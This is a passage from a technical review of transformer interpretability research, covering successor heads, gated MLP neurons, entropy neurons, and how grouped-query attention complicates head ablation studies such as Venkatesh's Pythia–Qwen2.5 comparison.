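They found the features in two ways. First, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the effective embeddings of number tokens, and some of the features it learned were active for numbers with the same last digit. Second, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the last digit from the effective embedding, which gave one direction for each digit, f₀ to f₉.

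The mechanism has two steps:

1. The first MLP layer turns a token into a vector that contains the feature for its last digit, for example f₄ for "14".
2. The head's OV matrix maps f₄ to an output that raises the logits of tokens whose value ends in 5.

Gould and colleagues tested this by editing the vector that the head reads. For "fifth", one can subtract f₅ and add f₇, each suitably scaled:

e′ = e("fifth") − f₅ + f₇

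If the features work as described, the head should favour "eighth" over "sixth" after the edit. Such edits often changed the head's output as predicted, which shows that the head uses these directions. A probe alone could have picked up information that the head ignores.

The representation also seems to separate an item's place in its series from the series itself. Gould and colleagues learned linear maps that extract the two parts. Combining the part for "second" with the part for "month" gives a vector that decodes as "February". This explains how one head can handle months and numbers without storing each pair of consecutive items separately.

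The arithmetic fails most clearly when an edit should lead to a lower item. Successor heads favour items that come after the one they read, and swapping one digit feature for another doesn't remove this preference. Other studies found the same preference in GPT-2 small, where head 9.1 maps "78" to "79", "80" and "81", in that order, and in Anthropic's model, where the best head almost always lowers the scores of earlier items in the same list.

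Mod-10 features can't be the whole mechanism, because they don't distinguish "14" from "24", whose successors differ. The head must also use information about the tens digit. Mod-10 features also suit months and weekdays less well than numbers, since January and November would share f₁ and a week has seven days.

### Behaviour on ordinary text

Most text contains few lists of days or numbers, so Gould and colleagues also examined what head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B does on the Pile. They looked at the places where the head helped the model's predictions and found four kinds of behaviour:

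- Succession, as in the tests.
- Acronyms, where the head predicts the initials of a phrase that the text has just spelled out.
- Copying a token from earlier in the text.
- Predicting a number greater than an earlier one.

The last behaviour follows from the preference for later items. Acronyms have no obvious connection with counting, so the head seems to be polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. Ablating such a head on ordinary text therefore doesn't measure how much the model depends on succession. The name "successor head" describes what the OV matrix does to a chosen list of tokens, and the head may do other things on much of the text it processes.

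### The role moves between heads in Pythia-160M

Successor heads appear early in Pythia's training, around the same time as induction heads. Tigges and colleagues tracked them because they help with the greater-than task, in which a model must complete a range of years with a later year. The total successor score of the heads in the greater-than circuit later declined, but performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the circuit may rely on fewer successor heads, each with a larger effect on the logits.

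In Pythia-160M, the successor head role shifts from head 5.9 to head 11.0 late in training, but the two heads cannot have quite the same function. Head 5.9 has six layers after it, so later components can read and modify its output. Head 11.0 is in the last layer, and Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so no other head or MLP can read its output and it can only affect the logits directly.

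This matters because the score measures only the direct path from a head to the logits. Head 5.9 could have kept supplying information about the next item in a form that later layers translate, and its score would still have fallen. Patching its output at a late checkpoint would show whether it still contributes. Without that test, the safest reading is that direct succession moved from one head to another.

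### Circuits for continuing a sequence

To continue "1 2 3", a model needs a successor head and also components that recognize that the items form a sequence and find the latest one. Lan and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for these components in three tasks, using numerals, number words and months. Their prompts put the items among other words, for example by naming three people born in February, March and April and leaving a fourth person's month blank. For the baseline, they replaced the items with random ones from the same series.

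They removed components one at a time, replacing each with its average on the baseline prompts, and kept only those whose removal pushed performance below 80%. Performance is the logit difference between the next item and the last one shown, as a percentage of the intact model's. They repeated a simpler version of the search in Llama 2 7B. The table shows how far performance fell when they removed one head from each circuit.

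| Model and head | Suggested role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small 4.4 | Detects neighbouring items in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small 7.11 | Brings sequence information to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-2 small 9.1 | Successor head | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B 5.25 | Detects neighbouring items in order | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B 16.0 | Unclear | 27% | 14% | 14% |
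| Llama 2 7B 20.17 | Successor head | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Heads 4.4 and 5.25 match well, since in both, items attend to earlier items of the same series only if the series is in order. The two successor heads both attend from the last token mainly to the latest item. The role of head 16.0 is less certain, and it only slightly resembles 7.11.

In GPT-2 small, the MLP in layer 9 may contribute more to the answer than the successor head, head 9.1. Lan and colleagues converted the residual stream to logits after each layer (the logit lens) and found that for most prompts the right answer appeared only after that MLP. Removing the MLP reduced performance by more than 90%. They suggest that it is mainly responsible for the answer and that head 9.1 boosts the result or serves as a backup.

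Given "August", head 9.1's top tokens are forms of "eighth" and "ninth" rather than months, and it is the only head in GPT-2 that turns a month into the next ordinal. GPT-2's MLPs read the output of attention in the same layer, so another possibility is that the head supplies the position in the series and the MLP turns it into "September". Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why removing the head lowers performance on the months task by 43%. It also fits the idea that models represent an item's position separately from its series.

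Head 9.1 would probably do worse on the original successor score. Given "six", it ranks "seventh" and "eighth" above "seven". This is a success under the top-five rule, but a miss if "seven" must come first in a list that includes ordinals.

In Llama 2, the circuits were much larger, with 80 to 100 components, and most MLPs were necessary. Zeroing all the heads in any one of the three circuits made the model fail on at least 96% of the simple sequences it had completed correctly, compared with 3% for 100 random heads. It also made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% for random heads. Lan and colleagues conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits. That may be true, but these sets contain nearly a tenth of the model's heads, and Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks can depend on the same components in Llama-3.2-3B.

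The evidence for the successor head itself is weaker in word problems. Zeroing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 made the model fail 37% of questions such as "If this month is April, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", compared with 13% for three random heads.

### Looking for successor heads by attention pattern

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used attention patterns as a shortcut for finding successor heads in three models with about one billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. A successor head reading "Monday Tuesday Wednesday" should attend from "Wednesday" to "Wednesday" itself. Xu therefore selected the five heads with the strongest attention of this kind relative to other positions and replaced their outputs with averages. The test used 118 sequences of days,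 months, ordinals and numbers.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Change with the five selected heads ablated, in points | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Average change with five random heads from the same layers ablated, in points | −21.0 | −57.5 | −21.3 |

The selection probably missed the successor heads, so these results probably don't show a failure to replicate. All five heads chosen in OLMo are in the first layer. OLMo has Llama-style blocks, so these heads run before the first MLP has produced the effective embedding and can't read the mod-10 features from it. Ablating any five heads in that layer does great damage. In Pythia 1B, the top head gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one.

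Xu also found that ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 28 points in Pythia 1B and 58 points in OLMoE. In a bare list, the previous token is the previous item, so these heads could supply the evidence that the items are in order, as heads 4.4 and 7.11 seem to do in GPT-2 small, without doing the counting themselves. Measuring the successor score in the same three models would show whether they also have heads that map each item to the next.

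### How deep the match goes

The behaviour of successor heads replicates well in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, and Anthropic's model adds a fourth case. Part of this evidence comes from the weights, because the successor score is computed from the OV matrix. But none of these studies uses the QK matrix to derive how a successor head finds the latest item, and the score treats each position as if it held a single token.

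The abstract features have good support too, though the evidence is uneven. Gould and colleagues report mod-10 features across architectures and sizes, which is stronger evidence than finding heads with the same output. Ameisen and Batson add independent support for the split between an item's place and its series. They analysed the score matrices of all heads with independent component analysis, which looks for patterns that combine to produce the data. One pattern advanced items while only partly preserving the series, and others favoured a whole series regardless of the item. They did not look for mod-10 features.

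The surrounding algorithm is less settled. Lan and colleagues traced the connections between components in GPT-2 small, but in Llama 2 they only listed the important components and compared attention patterns. It is therefore unclear whether Llama's MLPs complete the answer, as GPT-2's ninth-layer MLP seems to do. None of these studies tested Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma, and Llama 2 7B is the newest open model in which they identified a successor head. The successor score needs no prompts and only a few matrix products per head, so it is one of the least compute-intensive GPT-2-era tests to repeat on the untested models.

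## What gated MLP layers change

Llama, Mistral and Gemma have gated MLP layers, in which "the neuron is active" can mean more than one thing. Several findings about GPT-2's neurons still hold in these models. Pythia serves as the control because it has ordinary MLP layers like GPT-2's.

### Ordinary and gated neurons

An MLP neuron turns the normalized residual-stream vector x into one number, its value, and adds that multiple of a fixed output direction w to the stream. In GPT-2 and Pythia the value is

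value = GELU(r · x + b)

where r is the neuron's reading direction and b is a learned constant, the bias. In Llama and Mistral it is

value = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

where g is a second reading direction, called the gate. Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish. None of the three model families has a bias here.

GELU and Swish return roughly their input when it is large and positive, and nearly zero when it is very negative. In between they dip a little below zero, to about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for Swish. An ordinary neuron can therefore have a large value only if that value is positive. A gated neuron can have a large value of either sign:

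| Gate reading g · x | Linear reading r · x | Swish(g · x) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

The gate reading is the same in the first two rows, but the neuron adds 5.72 times w in one and subtracts the same amount in the other.

The sign of a neuron's value is also arbitrary. Negating both r and w flips the value and the direction it multiplies, so the neuron's output stays the same. Two training runs could learn the same neuron with opposite signs.

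Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which its value is highest. For a gated neuron, they also need the texts on which it is lowest. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) give the example of neuron 30.10972 in OLMo-7B, whose value ranged from −6.14 to 2.67 over 20 million tokens. Negative values make the word "when" more likely, and positive values make it less likely. Someone who looked only at the highest values would conclude that the neuron suppresses "when" and would miss its larger effect, which is to promote the word.

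Gated MLP layers also complicate labels based on output weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted late neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia into those that raise the logits of a set of tokens and those that lower them. A gated neuron can do both with the same weights, because its activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual activation sign from the angle between its two reading directions, but did not consider the guess very trustworthy.

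### Reading one direction and writing another

A GPT-2 neuron responds to one direction and writes to another, which may be similar to the first, unrelated to it or opposite. Gerstner and Schütze extended the comparison of these directions to gated neurons in 12 models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of a neuron's three weight vectors and counted a pair as aligned if the absolute value was above 0.5. The table gives the results for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons.

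| Class | Output direction w | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned with either reading direction | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned with r only | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | Aligned with g only | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite to r only | 3.5% |
| Depletion | Opposite to r, aligned with g up to sign | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | Aligned with r, and with g up to sign | 0.1% |

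In most neurons, g and r are nearly perpendicular, so describing one of these neurons requires both reading directions.

Conditional enrichment neurons show what the second direction makes possible. Suppose r and w are the same unit vector v. The neuron then adds

Swish(g · x) × (v · x) v

to the stream. The factor (v · x) v is the part of x that lies along v, so the neuron scales up whatever is there, positive or negative, by an amount that the gate sets. A single GPT-2 neuron can amplify a direction only when it is present with one particular sign. Real neurons are less tidy than this. Their cosines stay clearly below 1, so they add something related to what they read rather than an exact copy.

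Perpendicular reading directions can still pick out a single concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two as g and r has both readings positive in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a single reading is positive in half. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In OLMo-7B's neuron 28.9766, both readings respond to signs that "well" is the next word, and the value peaked after "Oh" in a text that continued with ", well". Gerstner and Schütze chose their main case studies from the last layers and expected them to be interpretable, so double checking may be less common elsewhere.

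The clearest difference from GPT-2 is that neurons in gated models tend to reduce what they read in the last layers rather than the early ones. In all 12 gated models, the median cosine between a neuron's reading direction r and its output direction w is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite reading and output directions were mostly in the first quarter of the model and were active on a large share of tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

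Gating is the best explanation for this difference. Pythia has rotary positions, untied embeddings and parallel blocks but behaves like GPT-2, so those features are unlikely causes. RMSNorm is also unlikely to be the cause, because the two OLMo models in the study use LayerNorm without learned weights and still show the gated pattern. But nobody has run exactly the same measurement on gated and ungated models of similar size, and Pythia-160M is smaller than all 12 gated models.

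Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the stream represents "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed for the next token. They have not tested this by ablation.

### The first MLP layer as part of the embedding

Studies of individual neurons support the claim that GPT-2's first MLP layer acts as part of the token embedding. Among the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found recurring across training runs, the most common type responds to one word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type are in the first two layers. Several often respond to the same word but differ in how they treat capital letters or a preceding space. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses them to extend the embedding. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) zeroed the recurring neurons of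 GPT-2 small one layer at a time, and zeroing those in the first layer raised the loss far more than zeroing those in any other.

A gated first MLP layer can still act as a second embedding, because when its input is only a token embedding, it maps each token to a fixed vector, just as an ordinary layer does. Whether the block is parallel or sequential matters more. The first MLP layer's output is exactly a second embedding only in parallel blocks like Pythia's, where the layer's input is the token embedding alone. Llama, Mistral and Gemma have sequential blocks, as GPT-2 does, so the layer's input also includes the output of attention.

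There is little evidence from gated models that the first MLP layer extends the embedding. The 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied differ most in their first layer, so a result for Llama may not carry over to Gemma. They found a neuron in OLMo-7B's first layer, 0.1480, that responds to "Xbox" and whose weight vectors all resemble the embeddings of words like "box", as one would expect of a neuron that extends the embedding. The successor score offers indirect support, because Gould and colleagues compute it from the first MLP layer's output and it picks out heads in Llama 2.

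The direct test would be to delete the raw embedding after the first MLP layer, which did no harm in GPT-2 small. Nobody seems to have published this test for Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Anyone who uses the effective embedding to read weights in these models should run it first.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons in models that differed only in their random initialization. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the highest correlation that random mixtures of neurons achieved. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

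By this test, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Researchers who studied only GPT-2 small would therefore overestimate how often neurons recur. The similar rates in GPT-2 medium and Pythia suggest that rotary positions and untied embeddings make little difference.

Nandan and colleagues followed five GPT-2 small models through training using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They report that zeroing the universal neurons disturbed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons. This is hard to accept as described, because the other neurons would be about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, and GPT-2 small can't do indirect object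 identification (IOI) without its MLPs.

Neither study includes a gated model. Repeating the test would require several training runs of one gated design and a search that uses the absolute value of the correlation. A gated neuron may have the opposite sign in another run, and the original search would miss it because the correlation would be strongly negative.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

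One kind of recurring neuron has been tested in gated models. An example from GPT-2 medium is neuron 23.945, which has some of the largest weights in the model but hardly changes any logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that raising its value increases the number by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream, which shrinks all the logits together. Suppose one token leads another by 3 logits, which makes it about 20 times as likely. If the divisor grows by half, the lead shrinks to 2 and the token is only about 7 times as likely. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Such neurons are called entropy neurons because entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is.

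*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how these entropy neurons avoid changing individual logits. They write mainly along a few directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Stolfo and colleagues counted the 12 weakest of 768 directions in GPT-2 small as nearly ignored, and the 40 weakest of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

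They then replaced each last-layer neuron's value with its average and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the final divisor held fixed:

share through normalization = 1 − (change with divisor fixed) / (total change)

A neuron that acts only by changing the divisor has a share of 100%. The table gives the approximate share for each model's entropy neurons.

| Model | MLP type | Share through normalization |
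|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Ordinary | 80% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Ordinary | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gated | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | Ordinary | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | Gated | 30–40% |

Entropy neurons therefore don't depend on the MLP type, and the strength of their effect doesn't follow MLP type, normalization type or whether the embeddings are tied. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training settings may explain the variation. When they compared two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had an unembedding matrix that came closer to mapping its weakest directions to zero. They did not test whether dropout explains the differences in the table.

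Entropy neurons also have similar effects in GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. When Stolfo and colleagues capped neuron 31.3228 in Llama 2 7B at its average value, the model became more confident, and its loss rose on wrong predictions and fell on right ones. Capping neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small has the same effect. That neuron is especially active when text repeats, and capping it on the second copy of a repeated passage reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling induction head 5.1 cut the neuron's average value by about half, so induction heads help activate it. The entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B also change more than almost any other last-layer neurons when text repeats, but Stolfo and colleagues traced this to induction heads only in GPT-2 small.

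Gating could still change how many entropy neurons a model needs. GPT-2 medium has a neuron, 22.2882, that writes in almost the opposite direction to 23.945 and makes the model more confident. A single gated neuron could in principle either raise or lower confidence, depending on the sign of its activation, but nobody has tested this. Using a strict criterion, Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B.

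Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. They report these neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of which have gated MLPs, so it is unknown whether gated models have them.

### What sets the threshold

In the formula for an ordinary neuron, the bias b looks like the threshold that the neuron's weighted input must exceed to turn it on. Llama, Mistral and Gemma have no such bias. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia hardly use theirs.

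The normalized input to an MLP layer has a large average, m, that varies little across ordinary text. A neuron's average reading is r · m + b, or g · m for the gate of a gated neuron. If r or g points partly away from m, the average reading is negative and the neuron is off by default. Tuomi measured these average readings at four middle layers of each model, and the table gives the medians over neurons.

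| Model | MLP type | Average reading | Size of the m term relative to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Ordinary | −1.52 to −0.99 | 15–18 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | −1.08 to −0.74 | 38–43 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gated | −4.14 to −0.37 | No bias |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Gated | −0.21 to −0.07 | No bias |

Tuomi also tested the mechanism causally by removing the residual stream's component along its average direction at one middle layer. The share of positions where a neuron's activation was positive (for Qwen2.5, the gate's activation) rose by 32 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 30 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing the same amount along a random direction changed the share by about 0.01 points. Doubling the component along the average direction lowered it by 12 points in Pythia and 8 in Qwen2.5.

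Gating doesn't explain how the threshold works, since Pythia and Qwen2.5 respond so similarly. The source of m does differ. Bias terms throughout the model supply 10–32% of m in GPT-2 medium and 26–40% in Pythia-1.4B, but none in the gated models tested, which have no such terms. Dropping biases is a separate design choice from gating. Two of Meta's OPT models have ordinary MLPs but lack the mechanism, because a bias in their LayerNorm cancels the effect of m.

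In a gated neuron, the threshold applies only to the gate, while the sign of the value still depends on the linear reading. When the gate reading z is near zero, Swish(z) is close to z/2, so the value is roughly half the product of the two readings and the neuron acts less like a switch. Tuomi describes gated neurons as ranging from switches to multipliers. TinyLlama's weak average readings suggest that its neurons are closer to multipliers than Qwen2.5's, but the size of the average alone isn't enough to establish this. TinyLlama follows the Llama 2 design, but Tuomi did not test Llama 2 or 3, Mistral or Gemma.

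The result also somewhat supports the idea that zero ablation is noisy because later layers use a component's typical output like a constant. In Phi-2, attention and MLP layers throughout the model each add a small, steady amount to the average direction, so zeroing any one of them could make later neurons slightly easier to activate.

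## Attention heads that share keys and values

Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 use grouped-query attention to save memory, since a model generating text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 key-value (KV) heads, so it stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would without sharing.

Sharing also changes what an experiment on "one head" does. Zeroing one head's values disables only that head in Pythia, but six or seven heads in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues from such experiments that shared attention concentrates circuits in very few heads, which would make many large models easier to analyse than expected. The experiments don't establish this, mainly because they count a whole group as one head.

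### What a group shares

Suppose a layer has H query heads and G KV heads, so that each KV head serves r = H/G query heads. For query head h in group g, the score and the output are

score_h(i, j) = (Q_h xᵢ) · (K_g xⱼ)

out_h(i) = O_h · Σⱼ A_h(i, j) · V_g xⱼ

Each head has its own query weights Q_h and output weights O_h, but shares the key weights K_g and value weights V_g with the other heads in its group. A_h is the head's attention pattern, computed by applying a softmax to its scores as before. Two heads in one group can therefore attend to different tokens and write different things, but they read the same part of the residual stream.

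Sharing values limits what an attention layer can move. In the usual design, the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, so the layer's values can carry every direction in the stream. When r heads share each set of keys and values, the layer's values can carry at most 1/r of the stream's dimensions, which is a sixth in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Sharing keys and values also changes how heads compose. An earlier head can still influence the queries of a single later head, but anything it writes into the keys or values reaches every head in the group. For example, if a previous-token head writes the identity of the preceding token at a position, that information enters the keys shared by the whole group, and only the heads with matching queries will attend there.

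### Which interventions still act on one head

| What the researcher changes | Ordinary attention | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One head | One head |
| Attention pattern | One head | One head |
| Output | One head | One head |
| Key | One head | The whole group |
| Value | One head | The whole group |

In ordinary attention, a head's output is a weighted sum of its values, so researchers could disable a head by zeroing either its output or its values at every position. In a grouped model, several heads share the same values, so only zeroing the output isolates one head. Code written for GPT-2 that zeroes values can disable a whole group without warning.

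TransformerLens, the analysis library that Venkatesh used, can get around this. Its *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* shows one set of queries per query head but one set of keys and values per KV head. An optional setting gives each query head its own copy of the keys and values, so a researcher can alter one head's keys without changing those of the other heads in its group.

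For the IOI circuit, path patching from S-inhibition heads into the queries of name movers would work in Llama 3 or Gemma 2 just as in GPT-2 small, because each head still has its own queries. Patching previous-token heads into the keys of induction heads would require a separate copy of the shared keys for each head.

Some studies already intervene on single heads in models whose heads share keys and values. Crosbie and Shutova, for example, blocked the induction pattern in Llama-3-8B. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies reasoning models, including one built on a 1.5B Qwen model. It removes the vector that a head writes to the residual stream and treats the resulting damage only as evidence that the model needs the head.

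Even an intervention on a head's output can affect the wrong heads. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of all 12 heads and multiplies them by a single output matrix. Zeroing a head's slice before this multiplication removes the head, but zeroing the same slice afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second method in an existing program and compared the two on GPT-2 small. The two methods' importance scores for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

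### Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

- IOI, on 500 sentences whose names were each one token long.
- Induction, on 200 random sequences in which a pair A B appears once and A returns at the end.
- Factual recall, on 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. He tested each model on the facts it knew, and again on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

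He scored every head, ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of performance.

| Model | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
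| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models needed 1 to 6 ablations and the Pythia models 2 to 135. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. He says the circuits in Qwen2.5 are also more stable, because the same heads matter for easy and hard facts, whereas the top head in Pythia-6.9B moves from layer 4 to layer 16. If he is right, a safety monitor built on a circuit would be more reliable in a model whose attention heads share keys and values.

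He also reports that the location of the most important head changes suddenly with model size. For factual recall, it is layer 4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B but layer 0 in the two larger models, and for IOI it moves from layer 23 to layer 0. The evidence for the smallest model is inconsistent, since the paper's text gives eight ablations for factual recall and its table gives one.

### Counting the same thing in both families

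Venkatesh ablated heads by zeroing their values, and he acknowledges that in Qwen2.5 this removes every query head that shares those values. The five IOI heads he ranks as most important are 0.6 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.1 to 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, all five belong to one group, as one would expect if every head in the group received the score of the KV head they share.

The next table converts the Qwen2.5 counts into numbers of silenced query heads, in order of model size. The ranges for induction depend on whether the ablated heads were in the same group, and they hold only if he ablated heads the same way in every task.

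| Task | Pythia, heads silenced | Qwen2.5, query heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction | More than 20, 22, 28 | 7–14, 6–36, 7–42 |
| Facts the model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Facts the family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 7, 6, 7 |

By this count, Pythia has the more concentrated IOI circuit, and the difference in induction is uncertain. Factual recall is the only task that still clearly favours Qwen2.5, though Pythia-6.9B is an exception on the facts it recalls correctly.

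The original count treats the KV head as the unit, which is useful for anyone who wants to disable a behaviour with one intervention, because all the query heads in a group depend on the same values. But that dependence follows from the design and would hold even if the six or seven query heads did unrelated things, so the count doesn't show whether training concentrates the computation. Testing that would require zeroing the outputs of query heads one at a time in Qwen2.5, or zeroing heads in sets of six or seven in Pythia.

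The factual recall counts also depend on how easily a model's answers change. Accuracy falls only when an ablation makes a wrong answer score higher than the right one. Pythia-6.9B had an average margin of 1.098 logits on the facts its family recalls and 0.647 on the larger set it recalls itself, so changing its answers on the first set should take more damage. This could explain part of the jump from 4 heads to 93 even if the circuit is the same.

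### Important heads in layer 0

A head can also rank first because the whole model depends on it. Damage to layer 0 can disrupt almost any task, as it did in Xu's test of OLMo 1B. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same group in layer 0 ranks first for both IOI and factual recall, which have little in common. General damage would affect easy and hard facts alike, so it could also explain why these heads are stable across both, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a clean circuit.

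His control was a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, and ablating it did no harm. This shows that zeroing values isn't always harmful, but not that layer 0 is special to IOI. A better control would be the only other KV head in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper also reports a 97.2% drop in that model's factual recall accuracy, from ablating one KV head according to the text but the whole layer according to the table.

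Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small shows how this can mislead even without shared values. The model had to finish a repeated sequence of four words, which induction heads should do. With the correct ablation, the five most important heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, none of which is a known induction head. The ranking was reliable, since ablating these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on new examples, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. But ablating them also hurt an arithmetic task, and the extra damage to copying was only 0.139 nats. In a larger rerun it fell to 0.056, which random sets of heads matched or exceeded 27% of the time.

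After the ablation, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models gave the wrong name a higher logit on average, with differences of −0.146 and −1.030. This suggests more than general damage, because a model that had lost all information about the names should have a difference near zero. The ablation may have removed what these models need to suppress the repeated name, leaving a tendency to copy it. This explanation would still be compatible with wide damage to early processing.

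### Small baselines and the missing induction heads

The models in Venkatesh's IOI experiment barely did the task before any ablation. The average logit difference was 0.290 to 0.546 in Pythia and 0.389 to 1.368 in Qwen2.5, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. At 0.290, the right name is only about 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues' figures imply a logit difference of about 4 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, so the two studies probably used different sentences or measurements. Venkatesh doesn't discuss the gap.

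Small baselines make the 80% threshold easy to reach, and Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences. The ranking still has some value, because its top head in Pythia-160M, 8.9, is the one that Dahiya and Blondin found suppressing the repeated name. They measured a drop of 2.66 when they replaced its output, whereas Venkatesh measured 0.108.

He also reports that Pythia-160M has no working induction heads. This conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' finding that the model's IOI circuit includes induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured induction scores in the same model and found that some heads strengthened as others weakened.

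Venkatesh's own results support this too. His best head in Pythia-160M gives 67% of its attention to the token that an induction head should attend to, but the model's loss on his test was 7.668 nats worse than random guessing. If random guessing means an even spread over about 50,000 tokens, the model's loss was about 18.5 nats, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

Most likely, the model has an induction head, but other components outweigh it on this test, in which the pair to be copied appears only once. Pythia 1B also did badly on a similar test by Xu. Ablating heads in a model that already fails can't show which heads matter, so the entry "more than 20" for Pythia-160M is weak evidence of how spread out its induction circuit is.

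### No controlled comparison yet

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention, and that isolating the effect of sharing would require matched models with and without it. He also gave Pythia sentences to complete but asked Qwen2.5 questions, so an ablation that disrupted Qwen2.5's handling of the question format would also have counted as a loss of factual recall.

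Tests in the original grouped-query paper and the Llama 2 report found that models with and without shared keys and values perform about equally well, according to Sebastian Raschka's online explanation of the design. The models could still have different circuits, but nobody seems to have compared the circuits of such a pair.

Among released models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B come closest to a controlled comparison of key-value sharing. It is the only design feature compared at the start that differs between them, although their training data also differ. Repeating Venkatesh's three tasks on these two models, zeroing head outputs instead of values, would be a much fairer test than comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5.

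### Induction heads under latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, saves memory differently. Each head has its own keys and values, but the layer computes them from one compressed vector c:

c = RMSNorm(D x)

value_h = V_h c

key_h = [K_h c ; RoPE(P_h x)]

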